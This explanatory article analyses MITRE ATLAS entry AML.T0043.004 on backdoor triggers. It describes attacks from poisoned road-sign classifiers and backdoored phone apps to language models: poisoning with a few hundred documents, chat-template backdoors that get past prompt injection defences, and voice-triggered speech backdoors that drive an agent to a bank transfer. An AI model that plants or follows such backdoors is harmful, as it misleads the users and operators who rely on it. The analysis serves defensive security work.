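# Insert Backdoor Trigger: MITRE ATLAS technique AML.T0043.004

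## What the ATLAS entry says and how it relates to poisoning

Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) is an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It covers the step of a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a signal to an input to make an already tampered-with model misbehave. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's aim, such as gaining access or stealing data, a technique is a way to achieve it, and a sub-technique is a specific form of a technique. The catalogue held 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies when MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025, it held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques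 and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE has also begun writing playbooks for defenders to rehearse attacks, according to its *Secure AI v2 release* (2026). The early ones deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a chatbot reads.

### Training, inference and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage, in which the model learns from examples, and a deployment stage, in which it handles new data, a process also known as inference. A backdoor attack involves both stages.

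A company is training a model to read road signs from photographs. In March an attacker with access to the training photographs adds pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow sticker, and labels each picture "speed limit". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs match the labels. The model therefore also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. In April the company tests the model on photographs without stickers and finds nothing wrong. In June the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, a car's camera photographs it, and the model classifies it as a speed limit.

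The hidden rule is the backdoor (many researchers call it a "trojan"), and the sticker is the trigger. The planting happens in March and the activation in June, and AML.T0043.004 covers only the activation.

Let f be the tampered model, x an ordinary photograph, and x + t the same photograph with the sticker in it. The attacker wants f(x) to stay correct for nearly every x, and f(x + t) to be a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. Researchers measure clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the chosen output. The company's April test found nothing because it measured only clean accuracy.

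The documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for making backdoored models to study, distinguishes backdoors from general data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to make a model ineffective. It also describes ways to plant a backdoor without mislabelling anything. In March, the attacker could have altered the weights directly or added training examples that were correctly labelled but specially designed. The sticker in June would look the same whichever method the attacker had used, which is a decent reason for a catalogue to give activation its own entry.

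### The entry, field by field

In the first sentence of the definition, the adversary "may add a perceptual trigger into inference data", so this step happens when the model is in use rather than during training. The second sentence adds that the trigger may be "imperceptible or non-obvious to humans". This seems to contradict "perceptual", which MITRE does not define. The word most likely means that the trigger is an image or sound that reaches the model through a camera or microphone, whether or not a person would notice it. According to the third sentence, combining the technique with another entry, Poison AI Model, gives the adversary the desired effect. The *Insert Backdoor Trigger* page in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, repeats the same three sentences.

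As the entry is worded, the adversary must add the trigger. If a yellow sticker ended up on a stop sign by accident, it would activate the backdoor in the same way, but the entry's wording would not cover the event.

The other fields come from the data file for edition 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). MITRE created the entry on 13 May 2021, about a month before the website opened. The date of last change is 27 May 2026, but almost every technique in the file has that date, so it probably marks a bulk edit. MITRE has rewritten the surrounding entries, but the definition is the same as in an older copy of the catalogue, except that "AI" has replaced "ML".

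The technique falls under AI Attack Staging, the thirteenth of ATLAS's sixteen tactics. MITRE describes this tactic as the techniques adversaries use to prepare an attack on a model, such as training a stand-in model, poisoning the target and crafting adversarial data. Inserting a trigger can count as preparation because ATLAS divides the activation of a backdoor into separate steps. In a case study of backdoored phone apps, MITRE records the placing of the trigger as AML.T0043.004, the attacker's access to the physical surroundings as a form of model access, and the model's failure as Evade AI Model, under the tactic Impact. The entry therefore covers only the step in which the attacker prepares the input.

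The entry's maturity rating is "Demonstrated", one of three possible values. MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025, long after it created the entry, to record the level of evidence behind each technique.

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (testers playing the attacker) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
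- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

ATLAS has evidence of backdoor triggers working on realistic systems but records no real attacker using one. The rating reflects only this evidence and does not measure how likely or harmful an attack would be.

The platform field reads "Predictive AI", ATLAS's label for models that classify or score inputs. The entry has none of the catalogue's labels for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), agentic AI or ordinary enterprise systems. It is hard to tell how deliberate this is, because the parent technique and all of its sub-techniques carry the same single label, and the entry may simply have inherited the label from the parent. The techniques for planting a backdoor, discussed below, carry the predictive, generative and agentic labels. Going by the labels alone, ATLAS covers planting a backdoor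 in a language model but has no matching entry for triggering it.

### A trigger among adversarial examples

AML.T0043.004 is the fifth sub-technique (the count starts at .000) of Craft Adversarial Data, AML.T0043. MITRE defines adversarial data broadly, as inputs that someone has modified so that they cause the adversary's desired effect in the target model. The stop sign with its sticker fits. But the parent's text then turns to ways to "develop the adversarial example", and it lists four:

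- White-Box Optimization, in which the attacker has full access to the model and computes the most damaging change directly;
- Black-Box Optimization, in which the attacker can only send queries and learn from the answers;
- Black-Box Transfer, in which the attacker optimises against a stand-in model and counts on the result carrying over;
- Manual Modification, which is trial and error by hand.

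Insert Backdoor Trigger is absent from the list, although it sits in the same family.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to exploit weaknesses that nobody planted in a model and make it err. In the notation above, the model f is fixed and the attacker searches for a change d that makes f(x + d) wrong. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the sticker t more or less freely and then changes f until the sticker works. All four methods on MITRE's list are ways to search for d. Inserting a trigger involves no search, which may be why it is not on the list.

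In one ATLAS case study, a red team set out to fool a commercial face identification service. According to MITRE, the team researched the target, got in through a valid account, and queried the service to learn which identities it could recognise. It then gathered public data, trained a stand-in model, and used it to optimise a visual pattern with expectation over transformation, a method for finding patterns that keep working under changes such as viewing angle and lighting. MITRE codes this step as White-Box Optimization, though by its own definitions Black-Box Transfer looks closer, since the team had full access only to the stand-in. Finally, the team printed the pattern as a patch and put it in the camera's view, without altering the service's model at any point.

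The attacker with the sticker, by contrast, must first gain access to the training data, the weights or the model file, and make sure that the victim ends up running the tampered version. Many people who could print a patch could not do this. Once the model is in use, the attacker has almost nothing left to do. For the phone apps, MITRE notes that the attacker needs only access to the physical environment at inference time. The attacker doesn't have to send queries that the victim might notice or train a substitute model.

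There are still fair reasons to file the technique under this parent. ATLAS sorts techniques by what the attacker does at a given step, and in June the attacker does what the parent's definition describes. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar grouping in their list of attackers' capabilities, where control of testing data serves both for making adversarial examples and for backdoor poisoning. In ATLAS's case studies, the printed patch and the phone-app trigger both end in the same technique, Evade AI Model. A guard watching the camera feed would also have the same job in both cases, spotting a strange pattern.

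The argument against this placement is that it can mislead the victim about what to do next. If the company retrains its sign model from scratch on clean photographs, the yellow sticker stops working, because the rule it depended on is gone. An adversarial example may well keep working, since such inputs often carry over between similar models (Black-Box Transfer relies on this). A reader who mistakes the trigger for an adversarial example would therefore look for the fault in the input or in the general fragility of image models, rather than in this particular model and whoever had access to it in March. ATLAS's advice adds slightly to the confusion, because its line about hardened models being more robust is the same for all five sub-techniques. On balance, the placement is correct for the step of inserting the trigger, but it describes the attack as a whole poorly. Adding a sentence to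 the parent technique's text to say that this sub-technique works only on a tampered model would fix most of the problem.

### Links to the planting techniques

ATLAS divides the planting of a backdoor among several entries, and MITRE has rewritten all of them. The table compares the older copy mentioned above with edition 2026.07.

| Entry | Older copy | Edition 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0018 | "Backdoor ML Model"; refers to Insert Backdoor Trigger by name | "Manipulate AI Model"; malicious behaviour may appear only for selected inputs or conditions; no reference |
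| AML.T0018.000 | "Poison ML Model"; the model learns to associate a trigger with the attacker's output | "Poison AI Model"; no mention of triggers or backdoors |
| AML.T0018.001 | "Inject Payload"; added code detects the trigger and bypasses the model | "Modify AI Model Architecture"; an added network can create a backdoor; no reference |
| AML.T0020 | "Poison Training Data"; refers to Insert Backdoor Trigger by name | "Training Data Poisoning"; may embed backdoors "activated by specific inputs"; no reference |

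The only technique for planting a backdoor that MITRE names in the trigger's definition is Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000). This made sense when that entry was about triggers. MITRE now describes the technique as changing a model's weights to alter its behaviour or performance, by editing the weights directly, training on poisoned data, fine-tuning the model further or interfering with training in some other way. The entry no longer mentions triggers, and MITRE doesn't name the two entries that do mention backdoors, AML.T0018.001 and AML.T0020, in the trigger's definition.

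In the phone-app case, the researchers planted the backdoor by adding a small network to the model. MITRE records this as Modify AI Model Architecture, a route the definition leaves out even though the case is ATLAS's own example of a trigger. The definition also doesn't name the route used by the road-sign attacker, who changed photographs and left the training to the company. That is plainly Training Data Poisoning. The outcome is arguably also a poisoned model, which would fall under AML.T0018.000 as well, but the entry doesn't make that argument.

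The AML.T0020 entry pointed to AML.T0043.004 until MITRE revised it on 31 July 2026. The older wording, which survives on D3FEND under the title *Poison Training Data*, said that the weakness embedded by poisoning "is activated at a later time" by inputs with an inserted backdoor trigger. Read literally, this wrongly meant that all data poisoning ends in a trigger. ATLAS's own case studies include Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users flooded with abusive language until it began to repeat such language to everyone, with no trigger involved. Because poisoning doesn't always involve a trigger, the "Realized" rating of AML.T0020 is not evidence of real-world backdoors. The revised text is more accurate and lists several possible results of poisoning, including targeted errors, bias, poor performance and backdoors "activated by specific inputs".

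After MITRE dropped the name "Backdoor ML Model" from AML.T0018, the entry's text (preserved as MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*) described changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware, but did not mention triggers. The revision of 31 July 2026 restored the idea of a model that behaves normally until it receives selected inputs, but still did not name the trigger entry. On the same day, MITRE added another sub-technique, AML.T0018.003, for tampering with the templates that arrange a language model's input.

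In the ATLAS data file, AML.T0043.004 has formal links to its tactic and its parent technique, but its connection to Poison AI Model appears only in the prose of the definition. A human reader can find that connection there, but software that follows only the formal links would connect the trigger to adversarial data and not to any technique for planting a backdoor.

### NIST's definition

In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to create a "backdoor pattern" and add it to both the poisoned training samples and the testing samples. The taxonomy describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. It therefore classifies the March and June steps together as one poisoning attack, whereas ATLAS puts the June step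 with adversarial examples.

NIST's wording also has a weakness, because it ties planting a backdoor too closely to training data. Elsewhere in the same taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues say that an attacker can mount a backdoor attack by controlling the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training, and that changing a model's parameters directly can also create a backdoor. Neither route requires tampering with the training data, so the claim that an attacker needs both kinds of data is too strong. The ATLAS trigger entry avoids this problem because it does not depend on control of training data.

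An investigator who found the yellow sticker in June and looked it up under NIST's definition would go straight to the training photographs. Using ATLAS, the same investigator would reach Poison AI Model and would have to think of checking the photographs on their own.

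## How triggers work in image models

To a model, a photograph is a grid of numbers, and a trigger changes some of them. For a patch trigger such as the yellow sticker, the rule is:

T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the photograph, p is the pattern, and m is the mask, a grid that sets how strongly the pattern replaces the photograph at each pixel. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pattern has a brightness of 0.9 at that point. The pixel becomes 0.9 if m is 1 and stays at 0.2 if m is 0. If m is 0.1, the pixel becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, a faint tint. The formula therefore covers both an opaque sticker in one corner and a faint overlay across the whole picture.

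### Scoring a trigger

The attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define both as probabilities over a set of test images, where y is the correct label:

- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = the attacker's chosen label]

This is the road-sign company example with made-up numbers. Each photograph is 32 pixels square, or 1,024 pixels in total, and the sticker covers a 4×4 block. The trigger changes 16 pixels, about 1.6% of the picture. The test set has 1,000 photographs, 200 of them of stop signs. Without stickers, the tampered model gets 940 right, a clean accuracy of 94%. An untampered model might have got 945, and a difference of five would not raise suspicion.

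Now the attacker puts the patch on the 200 stop signs. The model classifies 190 of them as speed limit signs, so the attack success rate is 95%. It still classifies seven as stop signs and classifies the other three as yield signs. Those three count as failures because this attacker wanted speed limit signs. An attacker who only wanted errors would count them as successes, for a rate of 96.5% (193 out of 200).

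Attack success rate and clean accuracy are more informative together than alone. For example, a model that outputs "speed limit" for every picture has a perfect attack success rate but would fail the company's April test, while an untampered model has good clean accuracy and an attack success rate near zero. Running the stickered photographs through an untampered model is also useful, because a sticker hides part of the sign and can cause a few errors without any backdoor.

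### Why one pattern works on many pictures

The sticker works even on photographs taken after the attacker poisoned the training data. The poisoned training pictures showed different streets, weather and angles, but they all had the sticker and the false label. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors, and linking the sticker to the false label reduces the error on all of these pictures at once. Many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and produce a strong signal wherever a filter matches. A filter that matches the sticker gives much the same signal on a sunny street as on a wet one. When a new photograph contains the sticker, the model's usual calculation produces the false label without any further computation by the attacker.

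*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) began this line of work. It describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network, checks its accuracy on held-out images, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the customer has specified the architecture and would notice the addition, so the trainer has to make one set of weights both classify ordinary images and respond to the trigger.

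The first test used pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original pictures, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues copied training pictures, gave each copy the trigger and a false label, and retrained the network with the copies added to the training data. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, 0.09% of the triggered pictures failed to produce the chosen digit, and the error on ordinary pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

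Some first-layer filters in the digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. The researchers found no such filters in the road-sign networks described below, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. They suggest that detection of the trigger developed gradually over several layers in these networks because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles.

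Gu and colleagues note that other researchers had already found single adversarial patterns that, like a backdoor trigger, can be reused to fool a model on many different pictures, though finding one takes a search. They also expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are cured, because a neural network's purpose is to recognise features and treat them specially.

### Road signs

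For a more realistic test, the same researchers used 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. As triggers, they tried a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The tampered networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these triggers, respectively, as speed limit signs.

Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the honestly trained network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three tampered ones. But in the network trained with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

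In another version, the yellow square was meant to trigger any wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor was 90.0% accurate on signs without the square and 82.0% accurate on signs with it. So the square lowers accuracy somewhat by covering part of the sign, but the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor worked with a real note even though the researchers had pasted the training stickers onto the pictures digitally, without matching the angle of the sign. They demonstrated this on only one sign, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would succeed on the street.

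In the last experiment, a user downloads the tampered American network and retrains it for Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and training the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The table shows average accuracy.

| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the tampered network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
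| From the tampered network, with trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived retraining because the user had kept the layers that contained the trigger neurons, but it was weaker. The attacker could no longer choose the label, and the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which the attacker multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons before publishing the network. That version also lost accuracy on ordinary signs.

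### Backdoored phone apps

The second network that the dishonest trainer could not add is roughly what researchers built in *DeepPayload* (2021), the study behind ATLAS case AML.CS0013. They had no customer to satisfy. They took finished apps from the Google Play store, extracted the models, and put a trigger detector and a switch inside them. If D is the detector, f the app's original model and c the attacker's chosen output, the altered model g works like this:

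- g(x) = c, if D finds the trigger in x
- g(x) = f(x), otherwise

According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers trained the detector on a general collection of images and several photographs of the trigger, without needing the app's own training data. They edited the compiled model directly, repackaged the app, and checked that it did not crash and that the detector worked. Someone could then activate the backdoor by putting the trigger object in front of the phone's camera.

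The researchers tried this on 116 apps and succeeded with 54, or 46.6%, including apps that recognise street signs, faces and cash. The additions slowed each prediction by less than two milliseconds and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. Since the original model was still there, the lost accuracy presumably came from the detector firing on ordinary pictures.

*DeepPayload* gives a success rate of 93.5%, but this is the detector's overall accuracy for one trigger, so it also counts ordinary pictures that the detector correctly ignored. For example, if a detector catches 44 of 50 triggers and correctly ignores 49 of 50 ordinary pictures, its accuracy is 93%, but the attack works on only 88% of the triggered pictures. The share of triggers caught is much closer to an attack success rate. In the study, it was 89.3% for an alert icon, 73.2% for a face mask and 58.1% for a handwritten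 letter.

The count of 54 apps measures only how often the researchers could alter a model and get a working app back. To attack a real person, they would also have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone through a compromised supply chain, as MITRE ATLAS notes in the case. Later work suggests that phone apps have remained exposed. *MalModel* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a backdoor attack to hide malicious code in the models inside apps, and the attack worked on 41% of the apps with models on the device.

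MITRE codes the planting step as a change of architecture, not as Poison AI Model, but writes in that step that the researchers "poisoned the victim model". MITRE may use "poison" loosely for any tampering, in which case the trigger's definition is less wrong than it looks. But a reader who follows the technique numbers would look for altered weights, and this attack can leave the original model's weights unchanged.

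AML.CS0013 appears to be the only ATLAS case that uses the trigger entry, in a catalogue whose cases now run to AML.CS0067. The entry's "Demonstrated" rating therefore seems to rest on a single 2021 study of phone apps. Anyone could see the three triggers whose detection rates appear above. The most similar ATLAS cases involve models that had not been tampered with. In AML.CS0011, for example, a red team used an automated system to alter a picture repeatedly until a model misclassified it, with changes too slight for a person to notice. MITRE ATLAS lists that technique as Black-Box Optimization.

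### "Perceptual" and "imperceptible"

If "perceptual" in MITRE's definition just means image or sound data, as suggested earlier, the wording works for some triggers and fails for others.

A yellow sticker fits MITRE's definition of a trigger because it is part of the image and is "non-obvious" in MITRE's sense. Everyone can see it, but few people would give it much thought. A faint overlay also fits, since it is part of the image and a person may not notice it.

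Everyday objects can also serve as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks triggered by glasses, T-shirts or reflections in a window. Such objects can work very well in the physical world, but the results depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality. A common object such as sunglasses will also keep activating the backdoor by accident, because many people other than the attacker wear them, and someone may eventually investigate. The dark corner in the digit experiment avoided this problem.

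Some triggers have no pattern p. The WaNet attack warps the whole image slightly, and BppAttack redraws it with fewer shades of colour. The patch formula doesn't describe these changes, and it is a stretch to say that the attacker "adds" something to the image. But they still change the image, and most readers would accept them as triggers.

Other attacks combine features of triggers and adversarial examples. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a generator to produce a different trigger for each picture. The attacker has to compute each trigger at inference, but has already done the harder work of training the generator. Another attack, AdvTrojan, needs both a tampered model and a carefully crafted change to the input. The ATLAS entry could cover the input in both attacks, but an analyst might reasonably add one of the optimisation sub-techniques to AdvTrojan.

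The word "perceptual" does not fit models that do not process images or sound. In AML.CS0000, researchers studied a model that detects malicious web traffic from packet headers, the lines of technical information that accompany a request. They fooled it by removing header fields, with no backdoor involved. If an attacker had instead trained such a model to classify any packet with a certain value in a rarely used field as harmless, that value would work as a trigger even though people do not see or hear packet headers.

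TrojAI's documentation includes a real example of the same problem, a backdoored program that plays a boxing video game. The program reads values from the game's memory, not the picture on the screen. When someone alters those values in a particular way, it stops playing to win and starts taking punches.

Both systems fit the definition poorly, although the traffic model is the kind of classifier that the entry's "Predictive AI" label covers. The simplest fix would be to delete "perceptual" from the definition. It would then cover stickers, overlays and packet fields, and the remark about imperceptible triggers would no longer seem to contradict it.

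### Faint triggers still leave traces

A trigger that people can't see may still stand out inside the model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks by the traces they leave in the picture, in the model's internal representation of it, and in the model's components. The table compares a plain patch with BppAttack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. In both cases the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data.

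| Measure | Plain patch | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original picture (PSNR, in decibels; higher is closer) | 25.8 | 40.5 |
| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of the full range | 81% | 2% |
| Separation of triggered and ordinary pictures inside the model (silhouette score; 1 is complete) | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Concentration in components that react to the trigger and affect the output (TUP; higher is more conspicuous) | 16.2 | 21.0 |
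| Attack success rate, ResNet18 network | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attack success rate, VGG16 network | 100% | 59.5% |
| Attack success rate, ViT-Small network | 100% | 3.5% |

The first four rows are for ResNet18. BppAttack changes the image far less than the patch does, but the model separates triggered images from ordinary ones almost as cleanly, and the last of the four measures is higher for BppAttack. This is expected because the model can only give a different answer if it represents the triggered image differently somewhere, however similar the two images look to a person.

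The patch worked on all three networks, but BppAttack's faint trigger lost much of its effect on VGG16 and nearly all of it on ViT-Small. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network the victim will train might prefer the more visible patch.

Of the attacks compared, BppAttack left the smallest traces in the image, Adap-Patch in the model's internal representation, and Grond in the model's components. Some traces may be small simply because the attack failed to implant a backdoor. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adap-Patch succeeded only 30.1% of the time. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded every network with an attack success rate below 60%, the same three attacks still left the smallest traces, but only two Adap-Patch networks remained in the comparison.

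A researcher can make these measurements more easily than a victim can, because several require the trigger, and some also require the poisoned data or an untampered model for comparison. The road-sign company in June would have none of these unless it had already worked out what had happened.

The study also shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor with one version of a trigger and activate it with another. In Adap-Patch and another attack, Narcissus, the attacker uses a weaker trigger in the training pictures and a stronger one at inference. For Narcissus on CIFAR-10, the similarity score was 24.2 decibels in training and 14.9 at inference, so the average squared change to a pixel was more than eight times as large at inference. An investigator who searched the training pictures for an exact match to the trigger used at inference could easily miss the fainter version.

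## Whether the definition covers language models

Attackers can plant backdoors in language models as well as in image classifiers. Whether AML.T0043.004 covers activating a backdoor in a language model depends on four questions, each drawn from part of the entry.

- Did someone plant something? The definition pairs the trigger with a tampered model.
- Did they plant it in the weights? Poison AI Model, the one planting technique in the definition, is about weights.
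- Does the attacker add the trigger at inference? In the definition, the adversary does.
- Is the model predictive AI? The entry has no other platform label.

For the road-sign attack, all four answers are yes. Each of the attacks below gets at least one no.

### A phrase learned from poisoned text

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere.

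They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model learns to predict the next token, and only gibberish followed the trigger in these documents, so the models learned to produce gibberish after it.

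To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attacker needed no more poisoned documents for the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

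Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their percentage. The model kept writing in English when it saw a similar-looking phrase, so a tester who guessed nearly the right trigger would probably have missed the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

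The study by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Gibberish is useful for sabotage but not for much else, and users would notice it. A backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses would be more dangerous, but the researchers tested this only in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller, selected set of examples. An attacker would have to get poisoned examples into that set, and the researchers note that the feasibility of doing so is less well studied. They also mixed in the poison themselves, so the study doesn't show how many pages would get past a developer's filters. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of today's leading models.

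For this attack, the first three answers are yes. The attacker plants the backdoor in the weights through the training text, and later types the trigger phrase into a prompt or puts it in a document the model will read. The last answer is no because the model generates text.

The platform label makes an odd distinction. Suppose an attacker poisons a spam filter's training emails so that it accepts any email with a certain phrase. The label covers the filter because it is a classifier, but not a chatbot backdoored with the same phrase, even though the attacker does the same thing at inference.

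### A tampered chat template

In ATLAS case AML.CS0064, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the chat template, a small program shipped with a language model that arranges messages into the text the model reads. The research behind the case is by Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They altered templates to look for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. If f is the model, m the conversation, T the original template and h a hidden instruction, the altered system works like this:

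- output = f(T(m)), if the trigger is absent
- output = f(h + T(m)), if the trigger is present

This resembles the detector and switch in *DeepPayload*, but *DeepPayload* replaced the model's output. Here, the model still writes the answer, and the attack works only if the model follows the hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues note that training models to be more reliably helpful may therefore make them easier to exploit.

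The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families on four programs for running them. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker, the models did so more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of performance when the trigger was absent.

They also ran 3,868 test episodes with agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser. The hidden instructions redirected the agents' tools and got past every prompt injection defence in the two test suites. Such defences check content as it enters the system, but the template adds its instruction after that point.

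The attacker needs a victim to download the altered file, but doesn't need access to the training data or the victim's computers. Many people get models from strangers who have repackaged them in GGUF, a file format that bundles the template with the weights. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files. MITRE records the case as an exercise by researchers, not as a real attack.

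*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) dates the first publication of the idea to July 2025. MITRE added the case to ATLAS a year later and filed the planting step under Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), the new sub-technique for tampered templates. It filed the activation step under an existing technique, Triggered (AML.T0051.002), a form of prompt injection in which a user's action or another event sets off the attacker's instructions. The case does not include Insert Backdoor Trigger.

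This placement is reasonable because the hidden instruction is text that enters the model's input, as in any prompt injection. In AML.CS0063, for example, researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation that Google's Gemini read, and an ordinary reply from the user, such as "Thanks", later triggered them. In both cases, an everyday event activates written instructions.

Fogel and colleagues treat direct prompt injection as a different class of attack because it requires access while the model is running and its effect doesn't survive a reload, whereas the altered template stays in the file. ATLAS accounts for this difference by giving the planting step its own entry.

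The platform labels fit less well, because MITRE labels Triggered for agentic AI only, yet some of the models in AML.CS0064 were only answering questions. MITRE evidently does not treat the labels as strict limits, so the label on AML.T0043.004 may not be one either.

Even without its label, though, Insert Backdoor Trigger would fit this case poorly. The attacker planted something outside the weights and doesn't have to add the trigger. MITRE notes in the case that the victim's ordinary activity can activate the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

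### Triggers that an innocent user supplies

A trigger can also be a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models. These backdoors activate whenever a particular person speaks, whatever that person says. The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning and some public recordings of the target, but doesn't need access to anything the target later says to the model.

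Speech recognisers normally learn to ignore who is speaking, since the same words should produce the same transcript. The researchers therefore first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart while it continued to learn transcription. Then they trained it on the target's recordings with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. When they skipped the first step, the model could still learn to output a fixed phrase, but it was worse at reserving that phrase for the target.

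Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, because a public dataset contained enough recordings of her. They used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program, and tested the result on real recordings from other sessions. Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, replaced the spoken words with the attacker's phrase in 90.2% of her recordings and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. For NVIDIA's Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and 0%.

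The backdoor was less selective in language models that take audio directly. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B produced the phrase for 92.4% of the target's recordings, but also for 19.5% of the recordings in one standard test set of other speakers. A backdoor that other speakers trigger this often would probably be noticed before long.

In another test, the tampered recogniser added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcript. An untampered agent then read the transcript and made the transfer in a simulated bank in up to 87.5% of cases. ATLAS covers the prompt injection that the agent received. But the speech model's backdoor acted earlier, when the target spoke, and Insert Backdoor Trigger describes that step badly. The trigger was the target's voice, which fits "perceptual" better than a typed phrase does, but the attacker did not add it.

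A speech recogniser is also hard to label. It produces text, which suggests generative AI, but its task is to identify the words in a recording, which is closer to classification.

A date could work in much the same way. Many chatbots receive the current date along with their instructions, so an attacker could plant a backdoor that waits for a chosen day and then acts for every user. The attacker would not need to do anything when that day arrived. The Sleeper Agents experiment, covered in the next section, used the year stated in the prompt as its trigger. MITRE's description of AML.CS0064 also allows for "contextual" triggers, although Fogel and colleagues' basic design uses a phrase.

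Krčo and colleagues cite an even more awkward case, in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger, so the inference data need not contain one.

### Attacks with no backdoor in the model

Some researchers use "backdoor" for attacks on models whose parameters nobody has tampered with. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for "inference-time backdoors", in which the attacker changes the system instructions or the user's prompt so that the model reasons through plausible-looking steps to a wrong answer.

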